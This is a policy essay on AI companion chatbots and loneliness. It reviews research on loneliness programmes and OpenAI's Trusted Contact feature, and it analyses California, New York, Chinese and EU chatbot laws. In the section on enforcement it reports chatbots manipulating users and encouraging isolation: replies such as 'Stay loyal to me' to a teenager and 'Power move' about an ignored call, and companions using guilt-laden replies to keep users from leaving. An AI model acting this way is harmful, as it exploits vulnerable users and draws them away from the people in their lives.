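An AI in an open group chat is very different from what *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* calls the "covert triad", in which one partner uses AI to shape messages without the other knowing. The paper borrows from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that a third party can reconcile two people, profit from their quarrel or deliberately divide them. An AI in a group chat could do harm too, but both people would see it happening and could object.

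It is less clear whether people want AI in their group chats. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported at the launch that most users so far preferred talking to AI one to one. An AI that joins a group can also compete with its members for attention. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a personal agent with its own name and phone number, which its builder added to existing conversations with friends. The friends came to treat it as someone they could address. Its presence also raised questions about who knew what about whom and how an agent should behave among friends.

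There is some evidence that AI can help a group talk. *ChatMuse* (2026) cites earlier studies in which chatbots made participation in group decisions more equal and supported conversations between peers about their well-being. *The Role of Generative AI in Facilitating Social Interactions* (Arets, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of AI designed to help people interact through activities such as storytelling, making music and sharing memories. It concluded that the effect of this AI on how connected people feel has not been studied enough.

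They also distinguish three roles that AI can play. As a tool, it helps one person prepare, perhaps by suggesting topics before a meeting. As a medium, it helps people talk to each other, for example by translating for a grandmother and grandson who share no language. As an agent, it takes part in the conversation. A medium seems the least likely to displace anyone, because it is used only when people are talking to each other.

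### Introducing people and helping them meet

The best evidence for introducing people to each other is the Canadian trial in which texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced first-semester students' loneliness. The researchers only had to pair students up and give them a reason to write.

Not every pair gets on. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) compared human and AI partners in a study of physical activity. Human partners could offer real connection, but they could also disappoint. One participant said, "You feel stupid when you try too hard and just get curt replies". The AI partner was always friendly, though participants felt the relationship had little depth. A service that introduces people therefore needs to make a failed match easy to recover from, perhaps by introducing several people at once or arranging another partner after two weeks.

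Technology can also revive an existing relationship. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used an Amazon Echo, a voice assistant, for at least half an hour a day. One man in his sixties used it to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among people whose Echo had a screen. The study had no comparison group without an Echo, so the fall may have had other causes, but the larger fall among people with screens fits the idea that seeing relatives helped.

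Few good trials have tested such tools. Meier, Buchtova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, screened 1,089 records and found only seven randomised trials that met their criteria, with 580 participants in total. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* recommends designing general-purpose assistants to support contact between people, since few users will want to give them up. An assistant asked to plan a weekend walk, for example, could find a date when three friends are free.

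### Involving someone the user trusts

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect that the user may be at serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

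This gives the user another person who knows to call, which a better reply can't do. But it covers only self-harm, so a man who has stopped seeing his friends and spends every evening with an AI companion would never trigger it. Extending it to social withdrawal would be difficult, because staying in with an AI isn't an emergency and many adults would resent a message to their brother about it. A milder version could remind the user and a chosen contact if they hadn't met for a month, provided the user had asked for this in advance.

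Users and families could also support others in the same position. A woman whose husband quotes ChatGPT in every argument might learn more from someone who has been through it than from a leaflet. People with AI partners already talk to one another on the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied. But the forum is a place to defend these relationships, so it may be less useful to someone who wants to leave one. The evidence on whether such groups help is indirect and comes from peer support for other kinds of loneliness.

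### Shared rules in schools, clubs and families

A rule that binds a whole group can give its members free time together, which one person's resolution can't. In *Time as a Network Good*, Young and Lim (2014) analysed two datasets covering more than half a million Americans. Unemployed people's well-being rose at weekends almost as much as workers' did, although they had no job to take a break from. Much of the rise came from spending more time with other people. Free time on weekdays did them comparatively little good because most other people were at work.

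Young and Lim call time a "network good", meaning that its value depends on how many other people are free at the same time. If a 14-year-old stops talking to her AI companion at lunch while the rest of her table are still typing to theirs, she has no one to talk to. She would have people to talk to if the school kept phones out of the dining hall. The study wasn't about AI, so it supports the reasoning behind such a rule but doesn't show that the rule would work, and some pupils might just eat alone.

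Rules can also be small and voluntary. Some guests at a dinner Schaeffer attended admitted they were tempted to ask AI about car repairs and home improvements instead of asking on the family text chain. A family could agree to try the chain first. Answers would take longer to arrive, but relatives might also share family news, such as an aunt's operation.

### Do programmes against loneliness work?

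Researchers have tested programmes to reduce loneliness for decades, mostly without AI. In social prescribing, a clinician refers a patient to a group or activity, often with the help of someone who knows what is available locally. Other programmes offer befriending, group activities or therapy. Therapy is a personal-orientation remedy, so these studies also allow a rough comparison with remedies aimed at families, groups and communities.

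The largest review, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), pooled 280 studies. Across 122 randomised trials, programmes reduced loneliness by 0.50 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 69% of participants end up less lonely than the average person in the comparison group. Psychological programmes had moderate effects, and programmes that offered social support or built people's networks had small to moderate effects. The benefits were about as large one to six months later. However, the researchers rated their confidence in these estimates as low or very low.

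In *What works to reduce loneliness*, Blodgett, Tiley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 programmes, including 20 that offered befriending, mentoring or peer support and six based on social prescribing or similar referrals. The table shows how much participants' loneliness changed from before each kind of programme to after it, in standard deviations.

| Type of programme | Examples | Change in loneliness |
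|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness | −1.05 |
| Arts, music or culture | Group arts activities | −0.87 |
| Several activities | Leisure and library services for older migrants | −0.54 |
| Other psychological programmes | Training in emotional and social skills | −0.51 |
| Social support | Befriending, peer support, social prescribing | −0.34 |
| One activity of another kind | Exercise, contact with animals or robots, food delivery | −0.01 |

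Therapy's lead in these figures disappears when only the studies with a comparison group are counted. Those studies are better evidence, but they make up only about half of the total. In them, programmes offering social interaction reduced loneliness by 0.69 standard deviations more than the comparison, and psychological programmes by 0.64. The psychological result could have been due to chance, and the social one came from only six studies, so neither estimate is precise enough to show which works best.

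Other reviews also find no type of remedy that clearly works best. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* pooled seven trials of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and found a reduction of 0.46. *The effectiveness of social support interventions on loneliness among older people* found a reduction of 0.60 across 19 trials with 1,809 participants, but the results varied so much between trials that the average is a poor guide to how well any one programme works.

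Meeting in a group may help. *Tackling social disconnection*, a review of earlier reviews, reports reductions of 0.53 for group programmes and 0.31 for individual ones. Digital programmes did slightly worse than others (0.38 against 0.49). Chance could explain either gap, judging by a rough calculation from the published margins of error. *The effectiveness of interventions to prevent loneliness and social isolation* covered older people living at home. Six of its ten more reliable studies found a benefit, and all six used groups for at least part of the programme, but the review's pooled estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a press release on Scimex, Lasgaard, a researcher on the 280-study review, also names group-based and in-person programmes among the most effective.

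All these averages may be too high. Participants know whether they have joined a choir, and may report feeling better because they expect to. One of the 16 trials in *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* reported an effect of 8.8 standard deviations, which is implausible for any programme. That review also found no clear benefit at follow-up, though only six studies had measured it.

If the true effect were only half the average, it would still be more than twice the 0.10 found after two weeks without AI. The comparison is loose, because loneliness programmes often recruit people who are already lonely and have more room to improve. The reviews also measured loneliness rather than AI use, so they can't show whether someone who joins a walking group will spend less time with an AI companion.

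### Cost, harmful families and privacy

Critics can reasonably object that community programmes are slow and expensive. A lunch club needs a room, a cook and someone to fetch people who can't drive, and it may help only 20 people. In Blodgett and colleagues' review, arts programmes worked better if they lasted at least a month or two. By contrast, OpenAI extended group chats from four countries to all logged-in users about a week after the pilot began.

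A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. If a programme reduces participants' loneliness by 0.5 standard deviations, and halving a chatbot's sycophancy improves users' satisfaction with their social lives by about 0.025, each participant gains as much as 20 chatbot users combined. But changing a chatbot with a million users would do as much good as putting 50,000 people through the programme. This treats loneliness and satisfaction as interchangeable, which they aren't, and both estimates are shaky. It also ignores who benefits, and helping 20 lonely people make friends may matter more than giving 400 contented people an improvement they would never notice.

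Social prescribing also depends on the person seeing a clinician. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites earlier reports of people who replaced their therapist with an AI companion or lost the motivation to find one. These people would not get a referral, but libraries, employers and housing associations could reach some of them, and so could the AI itself if it had information on which local groups had room.

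Some families and communities cause the harm themselves. One person in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study wrote that the last time they opened up to real people was before a suicide attempt, and that those people had abandoned them. Sending this person back to the same people could be dangerous. A teenager whose parents would throw him out for being gay has good reason not to want a chatbot to involve them.

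This is a strong objection to remedies that assume the family is safe, but associational remedies don't have to make that assumption. Trusted Contact lets an adult choose a friend instead of a parent, and either of them can end the arrangement. A support group or a choir can give someone ties that their relatives don't control. But a person with no safe relationships has no one to choose, and needs to be introduced to people before a feature like Trusted Contact can help. Group organizers also need to deal with bullying, because a newcomer who is humiliated in the first week may decide that the AI companion's criticisms of other people were correct.

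Privacy is harder to protect when more people take part. Axios noted that group chats could change how technology companies learn about people's social lives. OpenAI keeps a user's personal ChatGPT memory out of group chats and creates no new memories from them. People must accept an invitation before they join, but anyone in a group can share the link that lets others in. Adding a person to an existing chat copies the earlier conversation into a new group chat. If the woman invited her sister into the chat where she had called her selfish, the sister could presumably read the remark. Starting a new chat would avoid that.

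Trusted Contact shares no transcripts, so the friend learns that something is wrong but not what the user wrote. Human reviewers at OpenAI do assess the situation, which some users will dislike. Many remedies that bring people together in groups, such as a weekly football match, avoid these problems because they need no data about who uses an AI companion.

### Can a good social life protect people from a bad product?

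Friends can tell someone that a chatbot is flattering him, but he may not mention the chatbot to them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study of expectations, being closer to the chosen friend or relative didn't measurably protect people from the effects of sycophantic AI.

If an app hints at "one more thing" whenever a user tries to leave for choir practice, improving the choir won't stop the hints. The company has to change the app, or be forced to.

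But changing an app does little for people who don't use it. In the example of the ten friends, the five who don't use AI companions gain nothing from a better chatbot unless the other five start ringing them again. A standing Thursday dinner would help them directly, because it brings all ten together without anyone having to get in touch first.

Personal-orientation remedies work better when a user is in distress at two in the morning and everyone he knows is asleep. They can also help someone who isn't ready to meet anyone, and they don't depend on other people's cooperation. Family law, rather than either kind of remedy, determines what a spouse or child is entitled to.

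The best choice also depends on whether someone is lonely, isolated or both. Bennett cites a British study of about 4,500 such people, in which only about 9% were both and most were lonely despite having no obvious lack of contact. A lunch club could help a widower who sees nobody, while a student who feels lonely among her friends may get more from therapy that examines why she expects them to reject her.

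Some people will need help from both an AI product and a local group. A socially anxious man might rehearse a greeting with an assistant, go to a walking group, find nobody to talk to and decide not to return. If a volunteer had agreed to look out for him, he might go back. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning companion users to a companion that pressures them less to keep talking, a place in a local group, both or neither. They should also ask friends and relatives how often they had seen the user, since they too lose out when a user withdraws, and studies so far have rarely asked them.

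## What do laws on companion chatbots protect?

A law can force a company to change a chatbot even if users like it as it is. So far, most laws on companion chatbots require companies to tell users they are talking to software, to respond when someone mentions suicide, and to give children extra protection. A few provisions concern users' relationships with other people, but in California and New York these apply only to minors.

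JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 US states in 2026. Sixteen of the bills had become law by the end of July. A White House executive order discourages states from regulating AI but makes an exception for child safety, which led several states to focus on minors.

### Notices and suicide protocols

New York passed the first state law on AI companions in 2025, and it covers users of all ages. Under New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a companion's operator (the company that provides it) must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires the operator to notify users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after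 that. Users can't sue under this law, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple smart speakers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether the definition covers their general-purpose chatbots. It plausibly covers an assistant that remembers its users and consoles them after a breakup.

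SB 243 requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must make that disclosure regardless, suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

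A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 warned that tactics for drawing users back could amount to emotional manipulation of lonely or isolated people. The final law does not prohibit those tactics. A companion that tells a 40-year-old man his friends don't care about him breaks neither SB 243 nor New York's 2025 law, provided it displays the required notices and has a suicide protocol.

Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai doubt that notices can do much about dependence. In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, they argue that disclosure assumes a user who can weigh the information and decide, but a companion may weaken that ability over a long relationship. They would add protections that continue throughout the relationship, including deliberate friction. The experiments on warning labels also suggest that notices alone may not change much.

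### The 2026 laws for children

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It keeps SB 243's definition, so Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that it probably covers some general-purpose assistants. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone.

From July 2027, an operator that allows children must turn off push notifications and memory between conversations by default. It must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. The two-hour limit applies to each operator separately, so a child with accounts at two companies could chat for four hours a day. Operators must assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and large companies must later pay for independent audits. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*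 (2026), lists 14 kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties to minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements start six months later. California's requirement that chatbots remind minors every three hours to take a break therefore appears to lapse before the new limits begin.

New York's governor signed a second law on 28 October 2026, effective 1 January 2027. The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers almost any generative AI chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including general-purpose assistants. It exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they can't discuss anything else. It bans 12 "unsafe" features for minors, including flattery, claims to have feelings and the use of personal details from earlier conversations. The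 attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as court orders, damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

The table sorts the main provisions of the four laws by what they protect. Some provisions for children could also protect their relationships, so the categories overlap.

| What the provision protects | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The user's knowledge | Notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Notice at the start and every three hours |
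| The user's safety | Protocol for suicide and self-harm | Protocol for suicide and self-harm |
| Children | Time limits, no memory by default, no sexual content or simulated romance, limits on flattery and advertising | No sexual content, flattery, claims to be human or use of personal details from earlier sessions |
| Ties to other people (children only) | Measures against encouraging emotional reliance, hiding use, or keeping health and safety concerns from adults | Ban on encouraging secrecy, self-isolation, or avoiding help from suitable adults |

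### How could a state prove that a chatbot encouraged isolation?

New York's law bans features that generate "encouragement to maintain secrecy" about the chatbot or "to self-isolate". To prove a breach, the attorney general would need the chatbot's replies, plus evidence either of the user's age or that the operator hadn't checked it properly. Investigators could open an account as a 15-year-old, write "I didn't pick up when my dad called", record the reply, and repeat the test hundreds of times. They could also demand records of real conversations.

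The state wouldn't need to show that the child saw less of anyone. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than one against causing isolation, because isolation is hard to measure even in large trials. But lawyers could argue over what counts as encouragement. When Zane Shamblin ignored his father's call, ChatGPT replied "Power move", which sounds like encouragement. A reply such as "It's fine to call him tomorrow" probably isn't, and "You don't have to answer" could go either way. Shamblin was 23, so the law wouldn't have covered him.

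In other cases, different clauses would be easier to use. *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (Alegre, 2024) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that told 14-year-old Sewell Setzer to "Stay loyal to me" and not to entertain other women's romantic or sexual interest. Avoiding other romances isn't quite the same as isolating oneself, but the message also implied a personal relationship and made an emotional appeal, and New York's law bans both.

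Adam's Law requires measures against encouraging "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". It also covers claims to understand a child because of a "special or unique relationship". This second description closely fits ChatGPT's reply in the Raine case, which contrasted what ChatGPT had seen of Adam with the version of him his brother knew.

California requires only "reasonable measures", so one bad reply wouldn't be enough to prove a breach. Prosecutors would need to show that the operator had done too little, for example by releasing the chatbot after its own tests had found the problem. The required risk assessments and audits could supply that evidence. A child or parent can also sue, but must show actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, so a 13-year-old who has quietly drifted away from her friends might not qualify.

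New York and California also calculate penalties differently. New York allows up to $25,000 per violation, so if its attorney general proved 40 isolating replies and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million. California allows up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 per child for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore bring a penalty of $50 million.

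Rules against isolation also need to allow good advice. Adam's Law explicitly lets a chatbot give a child information about abuse, neglect or bullying. New York's law has no similar exception, but it would be odd to say that a chatbot encouraged a girl to isolate herself by helping her move from her violent father's home to her aunt's.

New York's rule bans memory to prevent attachment, but it may also prevent some replies that would encourage a child to spend time with other people. If a lonely boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to join the chess club, the chatbot may not be able to ask on Thursday whether he went. The rule would also conflict with Kirk and colleagues' idea of a companion that reminds users of their earlier wish to see friends.

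### Other states, Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In March 2026, Washington passed an act that prohibits manipulative engagement features, according to the Brookings Institution policy brief *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026). Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service (Eichen and Leong). A Virginia bill would have required large operators to identify users of any age who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk to them, but legislators sent it for further study.

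Congress has not passed a law on chatbots. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House approved a package of online safety measures for children by a large majority in June 2026. The package would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours, according to JCOTS. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

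Some federal bills would go further. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The sponsor of the SAFE KIDS Act wants to stop chatbots from "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence", as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports. The SAFE BOTs Act has weaker requirements, mainly notices, breaks and crisis referrals, and would fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also block states from legislating on the same matters, which could weaken stricter state laws, depending on how courts interpret the bill.

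The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (now SpaceXAI) to explain how they tested their chatbots as companions, limited harm to children and informed users and parents of the risks. The companies' answers could show what they knew about dependence, though the inquiry doesn't set new rules.

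### China and the European Union

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would have barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, for adults as well as children. It would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship. Providers with at least a million registered users would have had to submit a safety assessment. A rule about design goals addresses displacement more directly than the American laws do, but a regulator would probably need internal documents to prove a breach. The rule could also miss a company that aimed only for longer conversations but displaced a lot of human contact as a result.

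The European Union has no law specifically on companion chatbots. Its AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. It also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

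A companion that used guilt to keep a user from visiting his family might break the ban on manipulation, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion of his behavior and the significant harm. It is unclear whether loneliness counts as a vulnerable social situation. Alegre argues that the AI Act and European data protection law may already make some companions illegal, though it could take long and costly litigation to settle this. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, but the case concerned personal data and age checks rather than users' relationships.

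### Family law as a model

In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, Columbia law professor Clare Huntington argues that the state has an interest in people's relationships with AI companions similar to its interest in human relationships, even though the chatbot feels nothing. She answers the common objection that the law should stay out of private relationships by noting that it already supports good ones and intervenes in abusive or neglectful ones, because children and society depend on them. People also become attached to AI companions, and attachment makes them vulnerable.

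Family law also intervenes when one side has too much power. For example, a court can divide a divorcing couple's property so that the poorer spouse can afford to live alone. A company has far more power over a companion than the user does. If a state followed Huntington's argument, it might require notice before an update changes a companion's personality, or let users take their saved memories to another company. She also argues that therapy chatbots should face something like the licensing required of human therapists.

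Huntington doesn't treat every AI companion as harmful. In an earlier draft of *AI Companions and Family Law*, she notes that New York's Office for the Aging gives free AI companions to older adults and has a $700,000 budget line for the programme. The state now also bars chatbots from simulating a relationship with a child. Both policies make sense if the aim is to support relationships that help people and limit those that harm them.

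Her main proposals concern the user and the companion, so they would not directly protect a husband whose wife spends every evening with an AI. Fairer terms for the wife might even make the companion more attractive. Family law's interest in human relationships could justify protecting the husband too, but the law rarely forces adults to spend time together.

### Approval and recall

In the Brookings brief, Gaia Bernstein proposes treating AI companions as a public health problem. She identifies three layers of harm: missing safeguards against dangers such as suicide, designs that create dependence, and the disruption of social skills and relationships. She argues that most laws address only the first.

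Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Bernstein would similarly require companies to show, before launching a companion, that it has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators could recall companions already on the market until their makers fixed them. She sees proposed bans on companions for minors as such recalls, since companies could return with a safer product. Rules that apply to every company would also help cautious ones, which might otherwise lose users to competitors with more addictive products.

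This is the only one of the three proposals that would make companies produce evidence about displacement. A trial comparing users with people on a waiting list would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in how often the two groups saw other people. A company with millions of users could afford such a trial.

But a trial can't prove there is no displacement. Regulators would have to decide how much to tolerate, and a month-long trial would miss harm that takes years to appear. Companies also update their models every few months, so regulators would have to decide which changes require a new trial. Bernstein is right that the evidence justifies legislators' attention, but the small average effects found so far make a weaker case for drug-style approval of every companion used by adults. The case is stronger for children, because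 there is much less evidence about them and their social skills are still developing.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* describes a less demanding alternative proposed by Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, which would let people harmed by chatbots sue over defective designs and missing warnings, as they can with other products. These lawsuits could help adults whom the new state laws don't cover, but only after they have been harmed.

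### Banning AI sold as a replacement for people

Susie Alegre, a human rights barrister, wants countries to ban the sale of AI "designed to replace human emotional relationships". She compares AI companions that separate users from their loved ones to partners who use coercive control. She also points out that European legislators banned subliminal advertising without waiting for proof that it worked.

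The comparison with subliminal advertising is weak because viewers lose nothing when hidden messages disappear, but some users would lose a companion they value if companion chatbots did. Alegre writes that "Nobody needs an AI friend in their lives", but 30 students volunteered that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts, although their reports don't prove that it did.

Her ban could also miss some of the worst cases. ChatGPT wasn't designed to replace anyone's family, but it produced the replies quoted in the Shamblin complaint. A company could also avoid the ban by describing a romantic companion as a way to practise dating. A ban based on how products behave would close this loophole, but it would resemble the New York law more than a ban on companions.

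### Objections and replies

In the United States, a law that restricts what a chatbot can write may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. JCOTS notes that the amendment may protect users' right to receive speech even if chatbots have no right to speak. New York's law looks vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it bans "personal opinions" as well as dangerous content. A chatbot that told a 17-year-old it preferred her second draft might break the law.

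One response is to regulate how a chatbot works rather than what it writes. Rules on time limits, notifications and easy exits don't depend on what a chatbot writes about a user's family, though they may still face a legal challenge. Under both 2026 laws, if a court strikes down one provision, the others can stay in force. But the rules on isolation concern what chatbots write, so this wouldn't protect them if courts found that they restricted protected speech.

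**Privacy and age checks.** To protect children, a company has to know which users are children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification ineffective and prefers parental controls, industry standards and narrower safeguards. An adult may also have good reason to stay anonymous, especially when asking about leaving a violent husband.

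Both states try to limit how much age checks intrude on privacy. In California, a phone can send an app the user's age bracket without sending an identity document. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and they must generally delete the information immediately after the check. California also lets a company skip age checks if it gives everyone the protections for children. An adult would then have more privacy but less choice, because the two-hour daily limit would apply to her unless the company knew she was an adult.

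Parental controls avoid some of these problems, but Bernstein argues that children routinely get around them. The controls also depend on a parent who is paying attention and can be trusted with the child's information. California allows for parents who can't be trusted by letting operators withhold a crisis alert from a parent if it could put the child in serious danger.

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft covered homework tutors, coding assistants and other tools that pose little risk of attachment. The final law exempts some narrow tools, but it may still cover a tutor that can also chat about a pupil's friends. This breadth serves a purpose, since exempting general-purpose assistants would leave out ChatGPT. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying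 to shape state rules to exempt some key products. Small companies' objection to the cost is stronger, and California exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from its audits until 2032.

A law that stopped an adult like the contented translator from talking to her companion would need a strong justification. Bernstein answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments already regulate products that harm health. But when regulators take a medicine off the market, they usually have clearer evidence of harm than there is for companion chatbots.

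Changing the default settings would interfere less. JCOTS suggests that chatbots limit flattery and turn off romance by default, and let adults change both settings. It also recommends banning designs that make a conversation harder to leave than to continue. This would protect adults from the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found, without stopping anyone from continuing to chat. However, JCOTS would require an account for romantic features, so adults who wanted them would have to give up some privacy.
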